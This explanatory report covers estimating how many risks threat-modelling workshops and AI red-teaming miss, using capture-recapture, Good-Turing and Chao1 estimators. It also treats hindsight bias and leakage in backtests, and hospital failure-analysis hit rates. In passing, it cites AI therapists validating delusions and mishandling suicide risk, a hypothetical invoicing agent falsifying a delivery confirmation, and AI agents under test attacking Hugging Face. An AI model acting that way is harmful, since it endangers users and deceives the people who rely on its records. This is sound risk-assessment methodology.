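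Agreement varied a lot between tasks. For the blood test, each group listed 5 risks, and 4 of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed 5 risks and the HFMEA group listed 13, but none fully matched.

The groups also had different priorities. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list. Seven had no match at all, including recording the wrong dose. The SWIFT group picked three risks as especially important, two of which appeared on the HFMEA list, but not as high risks. If the clinic had held only one of the workshops, the problems it started work on would have depended on which one it chose.

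Potts and colleagues tested convergent validity, the degree to which two methods give the same findings when applied to the same system. They had no ground truth to compare the lists with. But both methods are supposed to find all the significant risks, so the lists would have been similar if both had succeeded. The lists differed, so at least one method must have missed some significant risks. It would have been harder to draw a conclusion if the lists had agreed, because both methods could have missed the same risks.

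### What neither group found

The researchers could check for risks that both workshops missed because they had older evidence about the service from investigations into the root causes of critical incidents, staff interviews, and records of the board that oversees clinical quality. They compared this evidence with the workshop lists qualitatively and did not count matches, so there is no recall figure.

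Both groups said little about communication with other health services, particularly general practitioners, which the investigations had identified as a key problem. They also said little about the choice and checking of the machine that measures clotting, or the suitability of the rooms. Neither group mentioned hygiene, needle safety, or mismatches between the electronic record and the paper record that patients keep. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. They listed only a narrower risk about understanding a new dose.

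The task diagram explains much of why the workshops missed these risks. It covered only what the service itself controlled, so it excluded problems such as a letter going missing at a general practitioner's surgery. But the investigations and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. The diagram also represented the service as a sequence of tasks, so it left out problems that aren't tasks, such as an unreliable machine or an unsuitable room.

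Scope doesn't explain why needle hazards were missed, however. Taking blood was part of the service's work, and the researchers expected any hazard analysis of it to consider needle safety. Perhaps the participants were so used to needles that nobody thought to mention them.

A system diagram can limit an AI threat-modelling workshop in the same way. If the diagram of the invoicing agent begins when an invoice arrives, participants who follow it step by step are unlikely to ask how a fraudster got onto the list of approved suppliers. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly in case the scope needs to change. A team could also read past incident reports before drawing its diagram.

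### Method, people or time

The workshops differed in method, participants and length, and any of these could have caused the differences between the lists. Potts and colleagues acknowledge the differences in people and time, but still conclude that SWIFT appeared less effective because HFMEA found more risks and more serious ones. Their evidence is thin. HFMEA found 18% more risks in almost three times the time, although its participants spent part of that time on ratings. The claim about seriousness relies on ratings that only the HFMEA group made.

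The participants' feedback doesn't settle the question either, because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, only HFMEA participants thought their workshop had identified new hazards. In the table, all five SWIFT participants and four of the five HFMEA participants said theirs had. The answers to the table's next question fit the text a little better, since only one SWIFT participant reported a changed understanding of the risks. But even reliable answers would be weak evidence of a discovery, because a hazard that is new to a participant may already be well known to the service.

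The study lacked a comparison in which two groups used the same method for the same length of time. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes one. Two groups of seven from the same London hospital trust each analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each group held four 90-minute meetings with the same two facilitators and received the same start and end points for the process.

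Each group listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists, about a third of each. Shebl reports the overlap as 17%, dividing 17 by the 100 entries on the two lists combined. This understates the agreement, because two identical lists would score only 50%.

The groups also disagreed about which failures mattered most. FMEA participants score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. For the failures both groups identified, these products added up to 1,165 in one group and 4,518 in the other. No failure appeared in both groups' top five.

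Changing the people was therefore enough to reduce the overlap to about a third. At the warfarin service, where the method and the time also changed, the overlap was about a third too if partial matches count as half. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because Shebl's groups drew their own process maps, which probably reduced their agreement, and one group included a laboratory manager while the other had four pharmacists. Still, the difference between SWIFT and HFMEA may have contributed very little to the mismatch at the warfarin service.

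### From overlap to a total

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for two lists of risks. Let *n₁* be the number of risks on the first list, *n₂* the number on the second, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. The first group found a share *m* ÷ *n₂* of the second group's risks. If it found the same share of all risks, then *n₁* ÷ *N* = *m* ÷ *n₂*, which gives

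*N* = *n₁n₂* ÷ *m*

This formula tends to overestimate when the samples are small, and it fails completely if there is no overlap. Potts and colleagues used a corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

*N* = (*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

They counted each partial match as half a match, which gives an overlap of 22.5 from the SWIFT side (17 + 5.5) and 23 from the HFMEA side (16 + 7). With the average, 22.75, the formula gives 62 × 73 ÷ 23.75 − 1, or about 190, which is the total they report. The two groups listed about 110 different risks between them, so about 80 would have been missed by both.

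The formula does not require a partial match to count as half. The table repeats the calculation with two other rules for partial matches, again averaging the overlap from the two sides.

| Value of a partial match | Overlap | Estimated total | Found by at least one group | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 258 | 117 | 141 |
| ½ | 22.75 | 190 | 110 | 80 |
| 1 | 29 | 150 | 104 | 46 |

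The estimated number of risks that both groups missed triples between the most generous rule and the strictest, although the lists are the same. Chance adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of rule. Potts and colleagues estimate that SWIFT captured 32% of the risks on the HFMEA list, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 43%. Dividing SWIFT's 61 risks by the ends of that interval gives totals from about 142 to 277.

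Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 144 failures for Shebl's groups, which had listed 83 of them. In the payment-protocol study by Aviv and colleagues, STRIDE-GPT's rows all mapped to 32 of the catalogue's 48 threats. With 48 threats on one list, 32 on the other and 32 on both, the formula gives an implausibly neat total of exactly 48, which would mean the catalogue was complete. It would make any catalogue appear complete, however short, as long as a judge matched every finding from the other method to something in it.

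### When the assumptions fail

Potts and colleagues say their estimate holds "under certain assumptions" but don't list them. The table lists the standard assumptions and adds one about false entries, which matters more when counting risks than when counting fish.

| Assumption | A way it could fail | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| The population is closed: the same risks exist during both searches | New software removes some risks and creates others between the workshops | Too high |
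| The searches are independent: finding a risk in one doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the other | The facilitators steer the second group towards what the first group said | Too low |
| All risks are equally easy to find | Both groups find the obvious risks and overlook the obscure ones | Too low |
| The matching is correct | The judges fail to recognise the same risk in different words | Too high |
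| Every entry is a real risk | Each group lists some failures that couldn't happen | Too high |

Some of these can also fail in the opposite direction. If the second group deliberately avoids what the first group found, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too high. If the judges treat different risks as the same, the estimate is too low.

The warfarin study satisfied the first assumption well, since both workshops took place on one day. Independence is more doubtful. The two groups had no contact with each other, but the facilitators had already heard the SWIFT group's ideas when they led the HFMEA workshop, though they tried not to let this influence them. The shared diagram and the matched professions would also have made the groups think of the same risks.

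Unequal chances of discovery can cause the largest errors in the estimate. Suppose a service has 200 risks. Fifty are obvious, and each group finds 80% of them. The other 150 are obscure, and each group finds only 10% of them. On average, each group lists 55 risks, 40 obvious and 15 obscure. About 33 risks appear on both lists, almost all of them obvious, because the chance that both groups find any given obscure risk is only 1%. The formula gives a total of about 90, so the groups would believe they had found most of the risks when together they had found fewer than 40%.

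False entries raise the estimated total, because two groups are unlikely to invent the same impossible risk. If ten of the unmatched risks on each warfarin list were not real, removing them would lower the estimate from 190 to about 137. All ten participants thought their workshop had identified realistic hazards, but nobody outside the groups checked each entry. If a language model wrote hundreds of candidate risks for a gap-finding exercise, someone would have to remove the implausible ones before estimating the total.

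Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 190 can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum. All of them concern risks that the groups had some chance of finding. Neither workshop could find risks outside the scope, so those risks can't affect the overlap. If communication with general practitioners involved another 40 serious risks, the estimate would still be 190. More workshops with the same diagram would make the estimate more precise but would still leave out those 40. Two groups can also both overlook something within their scope, as Shebl's groups did with omitted doses.

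### Estimates from repeated samples

Other estimators use repeated samples from one source instead of two lists. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the missing mass, which is the chance that the next sample will be of a kind not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the simplest form of the rule, which estimates the missing mass as the fraction of samples whose kind has occurred exactly once.

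Any sample could equally well have been the last one. If it is the only one of its kind in the whole set, it would have been new had it come last. The share of samples that are the only one of their kind is therefore a good guide to how often the next sample will be new.

Suppose the invoicing company asks a language model for one harm pathway in each of 100 separate conversations. After merging duplicates, it has 30 different pathways. Twelve appeared once, six appeared twice, and the other 12 account for the remaining 76 answers. The Good-Turing estimate divides the 12 pathways that appeared once by the 100 answers, so the next answer has about a 12% chance of being new.

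Chao1, an estimator from ecology, estimates how many kinds are missing from how many turned up once (*f₁*) and how many turned up twice (*f₂*):

total = kinds found + *f₁*² ÷ (2*f₂*)

Few pathways are probably left to find if most of the rare ones have appeared twice, but there may be many more if most have appeared only once. Here the Chao1 estimate of the total is 30 + 144 ÷ 12 = 42, so about 12 pathways are missing. This estimate is usually low, because a sample contains little information about pathways so rare that even thousands of answers might not include them.

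The company can also estimate how many new risks more sampling would find. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula from ecology that combines the numbers above. It predicts the following curve for the example.

| Answers collected | Different pathways expected | Added by the last 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 37.6 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 40.4 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 41.4 | 1.0 |

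This is a saturation curve, which levels off when further samples yield almost nothing new. The company might reasonably stop at 300 or 400 answers, because it would then have nearly every answer this model tends to produce for this prompt. A different model, or a prompt that mentioned suppliers' own AI agents, could start a new curve.

These estimates also depend on matching. Suppose a second judge decides that six of the 12 pathways that appeared once are reworded versions of common ones. The company now has 24 pathways, six of which appeared once and six twice. The chance that the next answer is new falls from 12% to 6%, and Chao1 falls from 42 to 27.

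*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, gives a real example of how far merging can go. A language model made up its own labels for 96 mentions of AI risk and produced 107 different ones. Many were near-duplicates, so counting the labels would have made nearly every mention seem to introduce something new. The researchers reduced them to eight broad themes, none of which suggested a category missing from their own list of ten. The right count for judging saturation surely lies somewhere between eight and 107.

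Small samples are another problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a bound on how far the Good-Turing estimate can be from the true missing mass. At 95% confidence, the bound is 52 percentage points in either direction for 100 samples, which is too wide to be useful, and about five points for 10,000 samples. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but a few dozen answers can't support a precise claim.

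Good-Turing also can't be applied to an ordinary workshop list. Participants don't usually propose a risk that is already on the whiteboard, so every risk appears once and the estimated chance that the next one is new is 100%. The same thing happens if someone asks a language model for 100 different pathways in one conversation. To use the estimator, a team has to let people or models repeat risks and record the repeats.

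### Millions of samples in software testing

Software testers are in a much better position to use these estimators. In fuzzing, a program automatically generates huge numbers of inputs for the software under test, and monitoring tools detect crashes and other errors. If a week of fuzzing finds no vulnerability, the tester has to decide whether to stop. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats this as a problem of discovering species. Each input is like an animal caught in a forest, and what the software does with that input, such as the path it takes through the code, is like the animal's species.

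If no input has exposed an error so far, the first one to do so would belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose an error. Böhme tested the approach by running a fuzzing tool called AFL on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and both improved as inputs accumulated. This was encouraging because AFL chooses inputs based on the results of earlier ones rather than at random, much as a human red-teamer pursues an attack that has begun to work.

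Fuzzing avoids two difficulties that threat modellers face. The fuzzer can generate inputs almost endlessly, and software can identify the path each input takes, so nobody has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

Even so, the estimate covers only errors that the monitoring tools can detect. Böhme gives the example of an attack that gains unauthorised privileges. Without a check for that problem, the fuzzer would record nothing unusual even if an input triggered the attack. The estimate also applies only to the fuzzer's next input. An attacker who has studied the code may go straight to an input that the fuzzer would almost never generate.

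### Red-teaming an AI therapist

AI red-teaming can also produce repeated samples, because testers can run many simulated conversations. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents act as therapists for 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. The 369 sessions included serious failures, such as validating patients' delusions and failing to de-escalate suicide risk.

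If further sessions of this kind stopped revealing new types of failure, the testing would have reached saturation only for those 15 patients and that one disorder. An AI therapist could still do harm in ways the testers hadn't found. Each simulated patient appears in about 25 of the 369 sessions, so the sessions aren't independent draws from everyone who might use such a system. A sixteenth patient with an eating disorder might reveal a new failure in the first session. Steenstra and colleagues don't claim to have covered everything. They describe the range of possible therapeutic conversations as nearly infinite and say that red-teaming usually tests "an infinitesimally small portion" of it.

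They also argue that harm in therapy usually builds up over many exchanges, as a patient's negative beliefs grow stronger, and that tests of single replies can't detect this. A team that tested only single replies could reach saturation after thousands of samples and still miss this harm. Testing only single replies would affect the team's results in the same way the task diagram affected those at the warfarin service.

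### Can anyone estimate the number of missing AI harm pathways?

No one appears to have published a credible estimate of how many AI harm pathways remain unfound, either for a particular system or for AI in general. The closest work estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a limit on the missing mass for testers who must decide whether a system is ready to deploy. Unlike simple Good-Turing estimates, this limit remains valid however often the tester checks it. A tester who checks a Good-Turing estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky batch.

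A limit of this kind would be useful to a developer, but it covers only failures that turn up when someone samples the system's behaviour. Many harm pathways also depend on what an attacker or an organisation does outside the system. The limit also weights failures by how often they occur in the samples, so a pathway that needs a determined criminal and an unusual combination of permissions may add almost nothing to the missing mass and still cause most of the damage.

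Growing capabilities also make harm pathways harder to count, because the set of pathways can change between workshops. Suppose an AI agent has 120 harm pathways and a first team finds half of them. The developer then releases an upgrade that closes 60 pathways, including half of those the team found, and opens 60 new ones. A second team finds half of the current 120, and about 15 of its 60 findings are also on the first team's list. The simple capture-recapture formula then gives an estimate of 60 × 60 ÷ 15 = 240 pathways, although the agent never had more than 120 at one time and only 180 existed across both versions.

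If the upgrade opens new pathways but closes none, the formula gives roughly the right total for the date of the second search. That total is out of date as soon as the next upgrade arrives, and the two lists can't be used to predict how many pathways that upgrade will add. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls listing all possible harms from AI "intractable" and warns that a quantitative improvement can cross a threshold and make qualitatively different risks possible. An agent that completes 18 of the 20 steps in an attack may cause no harm, but a slightly better version may complete all 20. A curve that had been flat for months could then start rising again.

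Published threat lists have the same difficulty. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Repository mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting. Some of the frameworks may date from before there were many interacting agents to worry about, but an estimator would treat this as a rare category that most frameworks had overlooked. The frameworks also aren't independent of one another, so an estimate based on their overlap would probably be too low.

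An organisation can still learn something useful from two searches if it keeps its claim narrow. It should keep the model, its permissions and its safeguards unchanged until both teams finish. Each team should draw its own system diagram, because both would likely miss any pathway that a shared diagram left out. The organisation should then report the estimate under strict, half-credit and generous matching, along with the date and scope. For the warfarin service, the three estimates of missed risks were 46, 80 and 141. If the estimates of missing AI harm pathways were the same, any of them would be a good reason to keep looking.

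A low number would justify much less confidence. Developers who argue that unlisted pathways carry little risk need to know how harmful the missing pathways are, and an estimate of their number doesn't measure that. At the warfarin service, SWIFT fully matched 16 of the HFMEA group's 72 risks but none of the 12 that the group rated most serious.

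## Hindsight bias and leakage in backtests

Evaluators can judge a gap-finding method by backtesting it against later incidents, since these show which of the missing pathways do damage. But whoever runs the backtest already knows what happened, and that changes how they read an old threat model.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage described the Gurkhas as few but brave and included the detail that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Participants then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other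 groups also read a sentence stating how the event ended, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

| Outcome of the campaign | Average probability without a report | Average probability after a report that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

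Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. People who had read different outcomes also disagreed about which facts had mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' caution at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

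In the second experiment, participants read an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it. The average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, participants had to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than 10.8. The third task is the closest to a backtest, in which a grader has to judge what other people could see at the time.

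*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate.

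FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of the original work and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of 0.12. The bias may therefore be slight in some backtests, but graders can't tell by introspection whether it is slight in theirs.

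*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs (2012) are more hopeful about asking people to explain how other outcomes could have happened. Physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, though they still showed some. Asking for more than two or three alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of another may decide that the actual outcome was inevitable. Expertise seems to help mainly in fields with clear and frequent feedback, such as weather forecasting, and threat modellers seldom get such feedback. Keeping the outcome from graders is therefore safer than asking them to disregard it.

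### How an old threat model comes to look prophetic

Suppose the invoicing agent enters a false delivery confirmation and pays for goods that never arrived. A manager opens the company's two-year-old threat model and finds the sentence "AI agents may take unexpected actions with financial consequences." The sentence now looks like a warning, but before the incident it would also have fitted an agent that paid a bill twice, deleted the accounts or ordered far too many supplies.

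The manager opened the document only because of this incident. Nobody searches old threat models for frauds that never happened, so nobody learns how many of them the document would also have seemed to predict. The manager is also unlikely to count the document's other warnings.

Roberta Wohlstetter described the same problem in her history of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Before the attack, the signals of it were obscure and could be read in conflicting ways. Afterwards, she wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, "a signal is always crystal clear". In a note on his early research in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says that her book strongly influenced his dissertation. The book showed how hindsight led people to blame a navy commander for missing signals buried in noise.

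False alarms use up an organisation's resources. If each test takes two days to write and run, testing a list of 300 pathways takes 600 working days, while testing a list of 25 takes 50. It's harder to tell which alarms were false. A pathway may have no recorded incident because a safeguard worked, because nobody noticed the harm or because the harm hasn't happened yet. A backtest should therefore report the length of the list and the effort needed to act on all of it, but it shouldn't count every entry without a recorded incident as a mistake.

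### When a language model reruns an old method

A team can rerun a threat-discovery method instead of grading the old documents it produced. The team might give a language model a system description from 2024, have it work through a set of guidewords, and check whether it proposes the pathway behind a later incident, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test. The main danger is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the model whose foresight the team is testing.

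A recent model's training data probably include reports of the incident. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether nine models could ignore what they knew when told to, using 477 questions from forecasting competitions. The models systematically failed, much as Fischhoff's participants had when given the same instruction.

Even partial leakage can greatly distort backtest results. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show why in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If a model without leaked knowledge would give an incident a 20% chance, and the incident happens, its error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three quarters, to (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The absolute reduction in error is largest for surprising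 outcomes that the training data covered well, which are the incidents people most want a gap-finding method to have foreseen.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, which would normally suggest leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and the check can't distinguish this knowledge from memorised outcomes.

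Comparing a new model with an older one can help estimate leakage. Suppose the new model finds the pathways behind 8 of 10 incidents from before its training cutoff and 5 of 10 from after it. The older model, whose training ended before all 20 incidents, finds 4 and 3. The new model's score drops by three and the older model's by one, so leakage accounts for roughly two of the new model's eight successes, assuming both scores would have dropped equally without leakage. This method overstates leakage if the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, and with so few incidents the estimate is rough in any case.

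Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a model's stated knowledge cutoff isn't reliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave no date for that November's meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. When its instructions put the cutoff in November, it gave the correct date, although it could have guessed from October reports of a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit. *HindsightBench* (2026) measures more directly where a model's usable knowledge ends on the task in question. A full audit of a mid-tier commercial model cost $19–30.

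Leakage gets worse if the model can search the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Later information got through in updated articles, boxes of related stories and pages with the wrong date. *ForecastGym* (2026) found leaks from every search provider it tested. One provider left 61% of its results undated, and its filter let them all through. With those results, a Gemini model had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the market managed with evidence collected live.

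*OracleProto* (2026) found far fewer leaks, in only 137 of 10,000 sampled search results (1.37%). But a model that reads 50 results would still have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks are spread evenly (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰). Search rankings can also leak later information, even when the pages themselves are old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Using a collection of pages saved at the time avoids articles that were updated later, but a modern search engine could still rank the saved pages using later information.

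The question can also give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A backtest run in 2025 can only score this question if the answer is already known, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be no. Questions written from news reports are often so specific that they can hint at what happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, and even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. In threat modelling, a prompt that asks whether an invoicing agent might falsify a delivery confirmation gives away the pathway that the method is supposed to find. A fair rerun uses the prompt and system diagram that people had at the time.

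A team can also inspect the model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the reasoning into claims and works out when each became knowable. This would expose a pathway that openly relies on a later event, but it may miss one that the model proposed because it knew about the incident and justified entirely with older facts.

### RiskLens and its twenty-month holdout

A temporal holdout reduces some of these problems, because developers build a system only on data from before a certain date and test it on later data. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) used one in *RiskLens* to test a tool that recommends past AI incidents to people assessing a new product. For a digital wallet, for example, the tool recommended an incident in which chatbot users could read other people's private conversations.

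Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance. They then trained a ranking model to predict these ratings from eight features, such as the type of technology, and from the similarity of the descriptions. The training data covered May 2023 to October 2024.

The holdout consisted of 150 products sampled from the following twenty months. The ranking model and a simpler text-similarity method each recommended one incident per product, and GPT-4o selected the more relevant of the two. It selected the ranking model's recommendation for 128 products (85.3%), compared with 86.2% in the evaluation on earlier products. The ranking model kept its advantage even though the share of products classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%.

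This is good evidence that the ranking model's advantage was stable, but it doesn't show whether the model can anticipate harm. Nobody checked whether any of the 150 products later caused harm, or whether that harm resembled the recommended incident. A win also shows only that one incident seemed more relevant than the alternative, which was sometimes a poor choice. In the earlier evaluation, for example, the text-similarity method matched an email marketing tool with an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

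The judge wasn't independent of the training either, because the ranking model had been trained to predict ratings from the same judge, GPT-4o. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 pairs (a kappa of 0.71), which is reassuring, but those pairs came from the earlier evaluation, not the holdout.

Tang and colleagues claim only that the advantage persisted. To test foresight, they could restrict the tool to incidents known by October 2024 and have it record the failures those incidents suggest for each later product. Outsiders would eventually compare these predictions with what the products did. They would also need to check predictions based on randomly chosen incidents, since some failures are so common that almost any list would include them.

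### Scoring old texts fairly

A sound backtest starts with a copy of the threat model saved before the incidents, because a live web page may include later edits. The team then selects incidents by a fixed rule, such as every case in one database between two dates with losses above a certain amount. If the team picks famous incidents instead, it will tend to pick ones that people remember someone predicting.

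The team also needs invented incidents, which are events that could plausibly have happened in the same period but, as far as anyone can establish, didn't. The people who write them shouldn't have read the threat model, and the invented incidents should be as detailed as the real ones. Fischhoff used a similar control when he gave most of his groups false outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe a partial version in forecasting, where researchers alter questions made from news reports so that the answer reverses. Many of the altered questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

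An editor removes names, dates and places from all the incidents and shuffles them. Two coders who don't know which ones occurred then look for the best-matching passage in the threat model and grade it on a four-step scale.

| Step | What the old text must contain | A passage that would reach it for the false delivery confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Category | The general kind of harm | "AI agents may cause financial losses." |
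| 2. Mechanism | How the harm comes about | "An agent may enter a false record in order to finish a task." |
| 3. Conditions or timing | When or in what circumstances to expect it | "This becomes likely once agents can release payments and meet invoices with no matching order." |
| 4. Test or safeguard | Something the organisation built because of it | "Before each release, we give the agent ten invoices with no matching order." |

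A passage reaches a later step only if it satisfies the earlier ones. A passage that describes a test usually does, since somebody had to set up the conditions and decide what to look for. The coders need dated evidence that the test or safeguard existed before the incident, and a promise to build one doesn't count.

It is hard to keep coders from knowing about incidents that were widely reported. The team can recruit people who don't follow AI news, ask them afterwards which incidents they recognised, and report the results with and without those incidents. A language model released before the incidents could serve as an extra coder if people check its work.

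### Nine real incidents and seven invented ones

Suppose a company's old threat list has 300 entries, and its authors announce that they anticipated 9 of the 10 serious incidents since. The team adds 10 invented incidents, and the coders match 7 of those to entries as well.

The list is so broad that it matches most incidents, whether or not they happened. Of the 16 incidents it matched, nine were real, so a match raises the chance that an incident is real from 50% to only 56%. Even if the list had no predictive value, nine or more of the 16 matches would be real incidents about 29% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between match rates of 90% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 60 incidents of each type.

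The table compares this list with a hypothetical one that has only 25 entries. Each row shows the number of incidents for which each list reached at least that step.

| Step reached | 300 entries: real | 300 entries: invented | 25 entries: real | 25 entries: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mechanism | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Conditions or timing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
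| Test or safeguard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short list shows more foresight, even though it missed half the real incidents completely, because it described the mechanism of four real incidents and no invented ones. That would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The team should choose which step counts as its main result before it sees the data. Mechanism is a reasonable choice because a tester can act on it.

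If a threat model's purpose is to cover what could happen, matching seven of the invented incidents is a success for the long list, because those incidents could have happened. But defending the list as coverage rather than as a forecast gives up the claim to have predicted the nine real incidents. The last row also shows that the company didn't use this coverage to build a test or safeguard against any of the 20.

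The result also depends on how well the invented incidents are written. If they are absurd, any list will seem to have predicted the real ones, and if they differ from real ones only in trivial details, no list can be used to tell the two apart. People who don't know which incidents occurred should rate them all for plausibility, and the team should replace any invented ones that stand out.

Acting on a correct threat model may prevent the incident that would have been the best evidence for it. If the company had tested its agent with unmatched invoices and fixed the problem, there would have been no false delivery confirmation to match with the prediction. The team can find some of these cases in records of blocked attempts and failed tests. It should grade them separately, because a company that looks harder for the threats it favours will also find more attempts that match them.

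## Hospital failure analyses checked against recorded incidents

Hospitals keep records of their mistakes, so researchers can run a simpler test than a blind backtest. They take a list of failures that a team thought possible and calculate the share of recorded incidents it covers. This share, called the hit rate, is the list's recall when the incident record is treated as ground truth. In four hospital studies of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hit rates were between 59% and 68%. Although these figures are similar, the studies differ in what they counted and when the incidents happened.

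### Antibiotic doses that nobody gave

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the work of the two hospital teams that had analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin in 2009. The teams' lists of failures overlapped by only about a third. Shebl and colleagues searched the hospitals' incident database from January 2006 to January 2009 and found 52 incidents involving the two antibiotics. They excluded 30, including those concerning children, dialysis patients or continuous infusions.

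Of the remaining 22 incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the database. In the last two, someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route.

All of these incidents happened before the analysis, so the study tests how well the teams covered known incidents, not whether they could predict future ones. The participants worked in the hospitals where the incidents occurred, which should have made the test easier. Their hit rate for later incidents might well have been lower.

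The teams' ratings also differed from those in the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The teams rated most failures five to seven out of ten for severity, while the reports recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst outcome while the reporters described what they had seen, so the reporters' severity ratings may reflect good luck.

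### Delays and missing scans in radiotherapy

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a similar check at an English cancer centre. Gilmore, a physicist, drafted a list of 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy from older risk assessments and his own knowledge of the service. His colleagues on a seven-person team scored them and suggested others, and the team settled on 36 in a two-hour meeting. The exercise took 29.5 hours of staff time.

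Between April 2017 and March 2019 the centre treated 750 lung patients with the technique, and staff reported 38 relevant incidents. The list covered 25 of them (66%). Of the 13 incidents it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others nobody took a scan that was due, and in another nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable.

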